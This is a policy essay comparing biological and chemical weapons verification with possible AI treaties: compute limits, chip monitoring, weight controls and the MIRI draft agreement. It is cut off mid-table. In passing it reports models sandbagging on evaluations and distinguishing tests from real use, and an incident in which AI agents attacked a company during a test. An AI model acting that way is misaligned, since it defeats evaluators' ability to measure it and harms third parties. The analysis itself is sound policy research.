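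CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes progress by the August session. Delegates approved almost all the paragraphs on what the verification talks should cover, after the Dutch facilitator borrowed wording from Article I, and they finished the section on confidence-building measures. They still disagreed about trade sanctions, who should fund cooperation, and how far the new bodies' own decisions should require consensus. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States also held out on several points.

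At the closing meeting the chairman announced that delegates had agreed 93.5% of the text, formally or informally. But all the agreement is provisional, so if delegates can't agree on the last few paragraphs, no government has to stand by the rest. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding", according to the United Nations transcript of the meeting. Some delegates, speaking only for themselves, have begun to ask whether a different forum might work better. CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol, where governments could work on investigations of alleged use without having to bargain over Article X.

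As of 4 December 2026, the group had not adopted its report. The group's last scheduled session opens on 7 December, and the annual meeting of all members follows a week later.

### The American proposal for AI verification

In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The offer was surprising because the United States had ended the protocol talks. Trump gave no details of how the system would work.

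In principle, software could search scientific papers, satellite images, trade records and the members' yearly forms for anything odd. It might detect that an institute has stopped publishing on a pathogen while a company linked to it buys large fermenters. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Annett, Giordano and Melley, 2026) argues that AI could assist human analysts in this way but should not replace them in deciding whether a country has complied. The paper calls for purpose-built systems that outsiders can audit.

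Smith and colleagues are more doubtful. The public data have large gaps, and peaceful and prohibited research often look the same, so software would struggle to produce evidence that could settle a dispute. The BWC also has no body that could assess the software's findings or hear a challenge to them. If the program flagged the institute with the fermenters, someone would still have to inspect it, and no member has agreed to allow that. The institute's government could also say that the program was wrong or that the Americans had rigged it.

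The idea has since become more modest, at least in public. In August 2026 the United States and Germany held an event for delegates on using AI to help carry out the treaty. The UNODA programme promised practical near-term uses and left more ambitious ones until models and data improve.

### Grading laboratories

Bijl and colleagues propose changing the question that inspectors have to answer. Their framework, which NTI published, would rate individual laboratories and production plants and would not require anyone to prove that a government intended to make weapons. Assessors would score each site from 1 to 4 on four indicators: technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. An unexplained stock of a dangerous agent would count against a site under technical risk, and a refusal to accept audits would count against it under transparency. The average puts the site in one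 of four tiers:

| Tier | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Strong oversight, high transparency and good safety practice |
| 2 | Probably peaceful, but safety and security fall short in places |
| 3 | Clear breaches of safety norms, concealed or poorly documented work, or unexplained activities |
| 4 | Strong circumstantial evidence of deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence |

A tiered rating has a diplomatic advantage over a yes/no finding, which forces inspectors either to clear a government or to accuse it of breaking the treaty. A government could accept a Tier 3 rating, repair its laboratory and save face. A Tier 4 rating could be grounds for a formal investigation. Assessors could also act on dangerous carelessness, which matters whatever the laboratory's purpose.

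Averaging the scores is a weakness. A site with an unjustified stock of a dangerous agent might score 4 for technical risk and 1 for everything else, giving an average of 1.75, close to Tier 2, which means "probably peaceful". The scheme could also rate a competent weapons programme with careful records and strict senior oversight more favourably than an honest but poor laboratory with neither. Bijl and colleagues recognise part of this problem and want to tie the ratings to help for poorer countries. They also concede that the scheme blurs the line between accidents and violations, that members would argue over the thresholds, and that the BWC has no trained auditors to apply them. Above all, the assessors would need access to the sites. Grading can't replace that access, though it might make governments more willing to grant it.

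### Counting the programmes

One review of the historical evidence counts 44 countries that have been suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915. It concludes that 23 of them had or probably had a programme, and that the evidence for the other 21 was too weak to support the suspicion.

The count of 23 can't show how much the treaty limited the spread of biological weapons. CBW Events argues that they did not spread in the way many people feared over the past half-century, and that the BWC played a major part. That may be right, but the period covered by the count begins sixty years before the treaty took effect, and some of the biggest programmes ended without it. Japan's ended with its defeat in 1945, and President Nixon renounced the American one in 1969. Many generals also thought germs too slow and unpredictable to be of much use, and governments with nuclear weapons had less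 need of them. To isolate the treaty's effect, a historian would need to know how many governments would have started a programme without it, and there is no record of most decisions not to begin.

The count of 23 is better evidence that the treaty sometimes failed. The Soviet Union expanded its programme after joining, and South Africa started one in the 1980s as a member. Iraq built biological weapons after signing but before ratifying. Those cases came to light through defectors, a change of government and a lost war, so there may be others that nobody has found, and the count could be too low.

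The 21 unsupported suspicions are another drawback of having no inspectors. Some of the suspected governments may have hidden their work, and others were probably innocent. An innocent government can publish its forms and invite foreign scientists to visit, but the BWC has no procedure for establishing its innocence.

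## What makes a prohibition possible to verify

An inspector who visits a military base to look for banned weapons also sees its guards, fences and permitted weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this exposure is the main obstacle to arms control. Two governments might both be better off disarming, but the access that would reassure one could also help it attack the other.

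### The trade-off between transparency and security

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman make the argument with a model of two states. State B can build a weapon, and State A wants to prevent it. In each period, A either offers B a share of whatever they are disputing or takes some costly action, such as attacking B or building weapons of its own. If B accepts the offer, it decides whether to spend an amount *k* on the weapon, which succeeds in that period with probability λ. If the attempt fails, A still notices it with probability τ. In a deal, A makes B generous offers as long as it sees no cheating.

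B will keep the deal if it expects to lose at least as much from cheating as it would gain. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

S is the most that A can offer B for complying, and it equals what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than under punishment. The term in brackets is the chance that A learns that B has cheated, either because the weapon works and B reveals it to gain leverage, or because A notices the attempt.

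As an invented example, suppose S is 10, G is 40, k is 1, and B has a 10% chance of success in each period. A then needs at least a 22% chance of noticing a failed attempt. If B gets better at building the weapon and its chance of success rises to 20%, A needs at least a 62.5% chance.

This minimum is the *transparency requirement*. Spies and satellites can sometimes meet it without B's help. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and competent spies could find the shipyard. When spying isn't enough, B has to let inspectors in, and there is also a maximum level of access, which Coe and Vaynman call the *security requirement*. Beyond it, what A could gain by exploiting its knowledge, plus what B could gain by expelling the inspectors and arming, exceeds what the two have to divide, so no offer can make both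 prefer the deal. If B can safely allow only a 50% chance of detection and A needs 62.5%, no level of access meets both requirements.

In the model, if inspections revealed only whether B was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however dangerous the weapon, because B could let A watch everything. Deals fail because inspectors would also see B's other secrets.

Iraq is their most striking case. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors went in to find and destroy the country's weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits, especially to Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office responsible for his personal security. The inspectors had good reason to go there, since the palaces were large enough to hide weapons work and the security office also concealed the programmes. But visits there could also show an enemy how to kill Saddam.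 The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

The case fits the argument better than it fits the model. In the model, each state knows what the other stands to lose, but the Americans largely didn't. A government that refuses inspectors because it fears a coup looks much like one that is hiding a bomb.

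Negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed verifying a ban on intermediate-range missiles through inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it couldn't accept them itself. The two sides settled on narrower inspections for the 1987 treaty. The Americans devised a sensor for the exit of a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar purpose. An independent inspectorate can also help by reporting only whether a state has complied, but both sides have to trust it to keep everything else secret.

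### Distinguishability and integration

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains the difference with two variables. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian one. It depends on what the two versions look like, how differently people develop and deploy them, and how quickly one can become the other. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and a closer look exposes more secrets when integration is high.

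Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies, some of which changed over time, giving 29 cases:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with few information problems | Warships, aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970, biotechnology after 1953: almost no agreements |

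They call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". The only agreement they found there is the BWC.

Limits on long-range missiles became easier to verify between 1964 and the early 1970s. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a missile freeze, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets still launched from large, well-known pads, so the Americans stopped asking for inspections and the two countries agreed to limits. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites for the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe credit the growing difference between missiles and space rockets, which a 1971 US intelligence estimate described. The two changes came at about the same time, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

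Arms control for satellites became harder over time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked the Americans to include the Space Shuttle in a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Inspectors could have checked what a spacecraft was for, but by then satellites also guided weapons and gathered intelligence, so inspections could have exposed military secrets. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

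The two variables are worse at explaining why chemical weapons got inspectors and biological weapons did not. In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe give the two technologies the same scores. Both have military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, have few uses as weapons, and are common in civilian industry. Vaynman and Volpe put them in different columns of the table because of which secrets mattered more in the negotiations. By the 1990s the chemical industry was mature and heavily regulated and had relatively few secrets for competitors to steal, and governments persuaded it to accept inspectors. Biotechnology companies were making new discoveries and fought to protect them. This account is plausible, but it depends on knowing how the negotiations went, and nobody could have predicted the outcome from the scores alone.

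### Quantity and time

Differences between the weapons are also part of the explanation. Tucker (1998) compared chemical and biological weapons in *Verification Provisions of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, while negotiators were working on the BWC protocol. One big difference is the *militarily significant quantity*, the amount that would matter in a war, which he put at 80 to 1,000 tonnes for chemical agents and kilograms to tens of kilograms for biological ones.

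A 1% error in the accounts of a plant that handles 1,000 tonnes a year would leave 10 tonnes missing. That is an eighth of the smallest chemical arsenal on Tucker's scale, but 10 tonnes of a biological agent would be enough for at least a hundred arsenals. Accounts of biological agents would be of little use anyway, because a biologist can grow a new batch from a tiny seed stock. Harris (2019) points out in *Dual Use Threats* that most biological agents also occur in nature, so a government can acquire one without buying it.

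Chemical and biological weapons also differ in *breakout time*, the time between deciding to violate a ban and having enough of the banned thing to matter. Tucker estimated that a government would need several weeks to convert a pesticide plant to make nerve agent, but about a week to convert a vaccine plant to make a biological agent. Workers could clean the vaccine plant by hand in about eight hours, though traces of DNA might remain, whereas nerve agents leave residues that are difficult to remove completely. A challenge inspection under the CWC can leave the accused state five days before inspectors get inside the perimeter. Tucker wanted biological inspectors to give no more than 24 hours' notice.

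Both differences make the transparency requirement harder to meet. With the same access, inspectors are less likely to find a few kilograms than a few hundred tonnes, and a short breakout time makes cheating more likely to succeed before anyone can react. Tucker still thought inspections were worth having, because a cheat who declared a plant would face routine visits and one who hid it would risk exposure in a challenge inspection. No CWC member has ever requested a challenge inspection, which has weakened that threat.

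### From missile silos to algorithms

All four variables can be applied to AI. In this table the quantities and times for the chemical plant and the fermenter are Tucker's, and the other entries are rough estimates:

| | Can an observer tell banned from permitted use? | Who uses it | Amount that matters | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Missile silo** | Yes, often from a satellite | Armed forces | Dozens of missiles, if each side has hundreds | Months or years |
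| **Chemical plant** | Usually only from inside | Most of industry | 80 to 1,000 tonnes of agent | Several weeks to convert |
| **Fermenter** | Sometimes not even from inside | Food and drug companies, researchers | Kilograms of agent | About a week to convert |
| **Large AI training cluster** | The building is visible but the work is not | Companies, researchers, armed forces, spies | Thousands of chips | Weeks or months for a training run, longer to build the cluster |
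| **Copied model weights** | No, an encrypted copy looks like other encrypted data | Anyone with suitable chips | One copy | Minutes |
| **Unpublished algorithm** | No, it may exist only in notes or someone's memory | Anyone who trains models | One person who knows it | Minutes to pass on, then a training run |

An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, compares a training cluster to both a missile silo and a fermenter. Like a silo, a cluster is a large physical installation. It needs a lot of power and cooling, and its chips come from a concentrated supply chain. But like a fermenter, it can be used for both permitted and prohibited work. To check whether a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips a company has, how they are connected and what they have been used for. The answers could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing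 power, which buildings are used for national security work and how a frontier developer trains its models.

Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic and put AI in the dead zone. They expect any signs of military use to be hidden in the code, and they expect governments to refuse to reveal code that they use throughout their armed forces and economies. Their appendix gives semiconductors and high-performance computers the same scores, low for distinguishability and high for integration. By that measure, a computing cluster is no easier to verify than a fermenter, and it may be harder because armed forces have so many uses for computing.

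But that verdict is about military uses of AI. A limit on the size of training runs would apply to a chatbot and a weapons program alike, so inspectors would need to measure how much computing took place and could mostly ignore its purpose. Large training runs are also harder to hide, since the one in the earlier example needed 10,000 chips for seventeen days, while a biological weapons plant could fit in a small warehouse. For a ban on large training runs, a cluster would therefore be harder to inspect than a silo but easier than a fermenter. For a ban on training models to carry out cyberattacks, inspectors would have to examine the work itself, which would make the cluster at least as hard to inspect as the fermenter.

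Even a limit on size would need some way to keep inspectors from learning other secrets. The War on the Rocks article calls this *filterability*. The monitoring system would separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state could check what information had left the building. The missile factory sensor did something similar in the 1980s. The article acknowledges that it is still conjecture whether anyone can do this for a training cluster, against a government determined to extract more. Better analysis software may also make it harder, because a rival could combine harmless-looking compliance records with satellite images and hiring data to work out a developer's plans.

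Copied weights are much harder to control than a fermenter. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. It would fit on a portable drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in under three minutes. One copy can produce any number of others, as a seed culture can, but a culture needs nutrients, equipment and a few days to grow. Running the model does require chips, but two H200s have enough memory to hold it, and a satellite could not detect two chips.

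An unpublished algorithm might fit on a few pages. To be sure that a developer wasn't hiding one, inspectors would have to read its files and question its researchers, and they would learn almost everything else the developer knew. It is hard to imagine a government giving a rival that much access. Counting chips would provide an indirect check, because an algorithm for training large models isn't of much use without a cluster. The check would get weaker with each improvement in efficiency, because a developer could train a more capable model without exceeding the limit on chips.

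### The political objection

Technology is only part of the reason the BWC has no inspectors. Negotiators left verification out of the original treaty partly because the Soviet Union would have rejected inspections. The United States had already decided that biological weapons had little military use, and it wrongly assumed that the Soviets would see little reason to cheat. In 2001, the United States ended the talks on a verification protocol by rejecting it, while other governments supported the protocol even though they faced the same difficulty of inspecting fermenters that have both civilian and military uses.

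The standard of proof is also political. Chevrier (1990), in *Verifying the Unverifiable*, distinguishes "adequate" from "effective" verification and argues that the BWC meets the definition of adequate. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that adversaries must be open to a deal before the technical problems of enforcing it matter. Jane Vaynman has since given politics a larger role in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), which argues, according to New Books Network's summary, that uncertainty caused by political change at home, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

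Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is an obstacle only because the trade-off is usually severe, so each side refuses the inspections that would satisfy the other side's hawks. This overstates the case, since the Americans also objected that the BWC protocol could weaken export controls, and that objection had little to do with what inspectors might see. But their complaints about biodefence secrets and confidential business information were examples of the trade-off. The technology gave opponents better arguments against the protocol than they would have had against inspecting missile silos, though it didn't make the protocol impossible.

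The 1963 nuclear test ban talks show how technical and political obstacles to verification can interact. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, according to War on the Rocks. The choice between three and seven was political, but the two governments were debating inspections because seismographs couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty they signed later that year didn't ban underground tests.

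## How general-purpose AI differs from a weapons agent

The CWC and the BWC ban things that someone can keep in a drum or a freezer. It is less obvious what an AI ban would cover. Lena Trabucco, a researcher on military law writing for the Hoover Institution, points out that AI "is not a single substance or weapon" but a group of technologies, many of which come from civilian companies. A treaty would have to name something more specific, such as a model's ability, the training that produces the model, the file that contains it, or a particular use of it.

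### Four things a treaty could ban

| Object of the ban | Example of a rule | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A capability** | No model may be able to guide a novice through making a nerve agent | Any dangerous model, however cheaply someone trained it | Abilities that testers fail to find |
| **An act of training** | No training run may exceed a fixed number of operations | Large runs, before the model exists | Small specialised models, better algorithms, later modifications |
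| **A stored model** | Nobody may keep the weights of a listed model | Models that already exist, including stolen ones | Hidden copies and altered versions |
| **A use** | Nobody may use AI to design a nerve agent | Harmful acts with any model | Models that a government has ready but hasn't used |

A ban on capabilities is closest to what most campaigners want, since they worry about what AI could do, not how many chips it took to train. But a developer finds out what a model can do by testing it after training, so a developer could break the ban by accident or dishonestly avoid running the test.

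A limit on training compute applies earlier and doesn't require inspectors to decide whether a particular model is dangerous. Its weakness is that compute is only a rough guide to ability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that models trained with a fixed amount of compute become more capable as algorithms and data improve. Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it use more compute before it answers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that this may make training thresholds less effective.

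A ban on stored models would work like the ban on possessing sarin. Inspectors could search for a banned model by its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents of the model's file. But a little more training would change the fingerprint and could leave the dangerous ability intact.

A ban on use would disrupt ordinary business least, but it would leave the same gap as the Geneva Protocol, which let governments stockpile the weapons they had promised not to use.

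The CWC's drafters didn't have to choose between these approaches, because bans on making, keeping and using chemical weapons can all apply to the same drum of sarin. An AI treaty could likewise ban making, keeping or using a "dangerous model", but its drafters would have to define "dangerous", and applying that definition would again require testing models for capabilities.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a good precedent even though chemical weapons have no legitimate use, because many of their precursors and production plants do, as does AI infrastructure. The comparison works for chips and data centres, but not for the models they produce. A sarin shell has no civilian use, so negotiators could ban it outright and focus their debate on the ingredients. A large training run produces a general model, which might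 help one customer develop a vaccine and another develop a weapon.

### What changes when the banned thing is a model

Chemists identify a nerve agent by its molecular structure, and two competent laboratories with the same sample should get the same answer. To assess an AI model, testers have to get it to perform tasks. The results depend on who the testers are, what instructions and tools they have, and how many attempts they make, according to Bengio and colleagues. In experiments, some models have scored lower on tests than they could have, which is called *sandbagging*. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to. A treaty would therefore have to specify how hard inspectors must try before they clear a model. Some tests have the model attempt parts of weapons work, so governments would have to trust the inspectors with the results.

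Unlike a chemical agent, a model can be stolen by copying it. An army that fires its sarin has to make more, and a thief who takes a tonne of thiodiglycol from the imaginary ink company leaves a tonne less in the tank. If an employee copies a developer's weights, the original file is still there, so a stock check would not reveal the theft. A treaty that let some developers keep powerful models would have to require them to guard the weights, because a single theft could give the thief the whole model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Some of the missing protection would probably take years to build.

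Giving up nerve agents cost the world economy almost nothing, because hardly any industry needs them. By contrast, at least 700 million people a week were using leading AI systems by early 2026, and a small number of models supported applications in healthcare, finance and education. Withdrawing one of those models could disrupt many services at once. Trabucco adds that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. A ban on models more capable than today's would be easier to accept, because no services depend on them yet. The MIRI draft would impose such a ban while preserving access to current AI. The world would forgo the benefits of the banned models, and nobody knows how large those would be.

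General-purpose AI is also hard to disarm. OPCW inspectors could watch workers destroy a declared bomb and then cross it off the list. A developer who deletes a model's weights in front of an inspector proves only that one copy is gone. If the weights are public, websites can take them down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded them can keep and share them. An AI treaty would therefore have to prevent the release of a dangerous model, because it couldn't undo the release. There may not be much time to do so, since in early 2026 the best open-weight models were estimated to be a year or less behind the best closed ones.

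Finally, sarin in a sealed drum does nothing until someone opens it, but an AI *agent*, a model connected to tools so that it can carry out tasks by itself, may do things that nobody ordered. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. The CWC mainly covers what governments decide to do. An AI treaty would also need rules for accidents, such as a duty to contain models during testing and report any that get out.

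This last difference is smaller for biological weapons, because a contagious germ also spreads without orders. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) argues that governments have not used these weapons partly because they risk infecting the attacker. Fear of losing control of an AI system could likewise give governments a selfish reason to obey a ban, but only if they believe the danger is real.

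### The drug-discovery experiment

A well-known experiment shows how these difficulties combine. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the American drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to tell a 2021 conference how someone might misuse its kind of AI. The company had never thought about this, according to *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a presentation by its chief executive, Sean Ekins.

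The company's software proposes new molecules that might make good medicines, and it normally penalises those likely to be poisonous. Fabio Urbina and his colleagues reversed the penalty so that it would favour toxic molecules. In less than six hours the software produced about 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic. Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors published the result in 2022 as a warning. They withheld details of the method, and the journal's editor and reviewers removed more.

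Nobody made any of the new molecules. As *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains, the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software, not that the molecules were as toxic as predicted. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) calls the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable because the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. That is a fair point, since a government that wants a nerve agent can make VX and doesn't need a new one. But the experiment is a useful test for a treaty, however large or small the threat is.

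None of the four bans handles this experiment well. A ban on capabilities would have outlawed the company's ordinary software, which could have been used this way long before anyone thought of trying. A limit on frontier training runs would not have applied, because the company's own server was enough for the work. A list of forbidden models would probably not have included a commercial program for finding medicines. A ban on use could cover the experiment, but an outsider would have had only six hours to notice it, and Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* notes its "eerie resemblance" to the company's daily work.

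A ban based on purpose, like the general purpose criterion, handles this case more sensibly. Urbina's team wanted to warn people, and the CWC permits work directly related to protection against chemical weapons. A military laboratory that did the same work to choose a nerve agent to produce would be developing a weapon.

It is hard to tell the two apart. For chemicals, the CWC's rule on types and quantities helps, and NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions* describes it as an objective test that protects against abuse of the intent test. Quantity is less useful for judging designs, because software can produce 40,000 almost as easily as 40, and someone might generate that many just for a conference talk. The type of molecule is still useful evidence at a drug company, which has little reason to collect nerve agents. It is weaker evidence at a defence laboratory, which does have a reason to collect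 them and is where an inspector would most want to know the purpose.

Ekins later made ten recommendations for preventing this kind of misuse. Several would limit who can use a model and how. For instance, a company could put new users on a waiting list, or keep the model on its own servers and let people reach it only through a connection it controls. He also asked whether his team should have done the work at all.

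### The intent problem

The drug company at least built its software for a specific purpose, whereas the developer of a general model wants it to be useful for almost everything and doesn't intend any of the dangerous uses.

According to OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, the CWC lists permitted purposes but never defines "chemical weapons purposes". Offering a chatbot to the general public would easily count as a permitted purpose. If the general purpose criterion were applied to AI based on the developer's intention, it would permit nearly every commercial model, including one that could help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

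The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to do harm, whatever its manufacturer intended. A general-purpose model could likewise be lawful in the developer's hands and unlawful in a particular user's. But a tank of chlorine usually has one owner at a time, while one copy of a model can serve thousands of people at once, each with a different purpose.

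Chlorine is a discouraging precedent for verification. It isn't on the CWC's schedules and it contains no carbon, so making it doesn't put a plant on the list for routine inspections. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* suggests that governments control such chemicals through national measures, such as reporting requirements and export controls, and notes that chlorine has recently been used as a weapon. So for the chemical that most resembles a general-purpose AI model, the CWC works much like a norm-only ban, apart from investigations after an attack and the unused right to a challenge inspection.

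A developer can try to judge each user's purpose. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) includes instructions for a program that decides whether a chatbot conversation involves chemical weapons under the CWC. The program should answer no if the chemistry is clearly for a permitted purpose and the conversation contains no guidance for an attack, and yes if the conversation would enable a real attack, even if the user describes it as research or a hypothetical question. The second rule partly serves the same function as quantities do for chemicals, because a user can't excuse dangerous content by claiming a good purpose. But a developer can apply these checks only to conversations on its own servers. It can't see what people do with downloaded weights, and a government that uses its own model would be checking itself.

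Lawmakers could also use foreseeable effects as the test instead of intent. The EU's AI Act defines the "systemic risk" of a general-purpose model partly by its "reasonably foreseeable negative effects", as *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) explains, and the Act's preamble mentions models that make weapons easier to develop. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) also argues that governments should regulate AI by its intended use and foreseeable effects, not by the hardware used to train it.

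Under a foresight rule, a developer could no longer avoid responsibility by claiming good intentions. But anyone can foresee that somebody will misuse a capable model. A ban would therefore have to set a limit on how much a model may help a weapons maker, and testers would have to measure that help. The European rules can be vaguer because they call for developers to assess and reduce the risk and don't automatically ban the model.

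A treaty could also test whether a model's abilities fit its stated purpose, as the CWC does with types and quantities of chemicals. A customer service chatbot doesn't need detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens. Bengio and colleagues report that developers can keep some of this knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data, although that may also remove useful abilities. A treaty could require filtering for general models but license unfiltered ones for laboratories that need the knowledge, much as the CWC permits small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals. The licensed models would still need monitoring, since *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* points out that a model able to help design a treatment may also be open to misuse.

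Filtering would suit a ban on weapons knowledge better than a ban on hacking, because programmers who repair security flaws need many of the same skills as people who exploit them. Neither filtering nor any other test of purpose would help with a ban on superintelligence, because those who want one expect superintelligence to be dangerous even if its developer only wants to cure cancer.

### Where AI is easier to control

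Training the largest AI models is easier to identify than biological weapons work, because it uses clusters of thousands of specialised chips that are unlikely to be mistaken for another kind of facility, such as a brewery. Lewis recalls that restrictions on breweries were even considered in early efforts to control biological weapons. He also cites the American bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, after satellite images and soil samples had seemed to link it to weapons work.

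Few organisations can afford such a cluster. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and calculate that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues. American and Chinese developers produced almost 90% of the notable models of 2024. A ban on large training runs could therefore start with two governments and a small number of companies, whereas the CWC needs the cooperation of nearly every country with a chemical industry. This is an advantage because, as Lewis observes, each additional participant makes an agreement harder to reach. But he also doubts that China is willing to negotiate seriously, and the ban would need China from the start.

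The advantage also shrinks over time. As algorithms improve, a capability that takes 10,000 chips today might take 1,000 in a few years, and someone who obtains a copy of the weights needs only enough chips to run them. Scarce chips may let governments see, for a few years, who can build a dangerous frontier model. They don't help with software like the drug company's, which never needed a large cluster.

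## Checking an AI ban through chips and data centres

Training a frontier model takes thousands of scarce, expensive chips, and the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) relies on this for its inspection system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would limit the computing used in a training run, require governments to gather nearly all their AI chips in monitored buildings, and put inspectors inside. It is the closest thing AI has to a draft Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), but it would let the United States and China each veto an inspection of itself, which the CWC does not allow any member to do.

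### The limits on training

The MIRI draft sets three thresholds, counted in operations (FLOP):

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

A developer in the middle band has to show its training code and data to the treaty's technical agency. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must each approve the run in writing. The developer can use only techniques on an approved list, and the agency can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. The agency can also grant exceptions, even above the ceiling, for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

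Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit compute because they want to stop a dangerous model before it exists, and nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. One of their precedents for a numerical limit is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, regardless of what the warhead was for.

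The ceiling is low enough that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. According to estimates in the MIRI draft, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train DeepSeek-V3 and 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. Many of the models above the ceiling have open weights, so the treaty couldn't recall them, and the separate limit of 10²³ operations is meant to stop anyone from improving them much.

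The draft sets the ceiling this low partly because training keeps getting more efficient. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. On that trend, about a year after DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, another developer could match it without exceeding the ceiling. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods.

Other campaigners would allow much larger runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals that name a ceiling. MIRI's is the lowest, the next is ten times higher, and the other two, at 10²⁷, are a thousand times higher than MIRI's. The choice of ceiling greatly affects how easily anyone could check the ban.

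### Why sixteen chips

The MIRI draft would let people keep small numbers of AI chips wherever they liked, but any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. The draft measures other chips in *H100-equivalents* and also counts memory and connections between machines, so that an owner can't get around the rule by using a different kind of chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many.

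An H100 has a rated speed of 989 trillion operations a second when it works with 16-bit numbers. Suppose sixteen of them reach half that speed:

16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

10²² ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.26 million seconds, or about 15 days

10²⁴ ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 126 million seconds, or about four years

The draft gives times about half as long, 7.3 days and two years, because it assumes 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast. On either assumption, the owner of a lawful unmonitored cluster could reach the monitoring threshold within weeks but would need years to reach the ban threshold.

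The rule gives much weaker protection against illegal changes to existing models. Sixteen chips would reach the limit of 10²³ operations in about five months, or about ten weeks with 8-bit numbers. Someone with a downloaded open model could therefore break that limit without owning enough chips to have to declare them. The draft allows the agency to lower the cluster limit, and gives eight chips as a possibility, but that would only double the time needed.

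### The draft beside the CWC

Much of the procedure in the MIRI draft has a counterpart in the CWC:

| | CWC | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad ban** | Toxic chemicals, except for permitted purposes | Superintelligence, and activities that materially advance toward it |
| **Measurable trigger** | Scheduled chemicals and tonnages | Training operations and cluster size |
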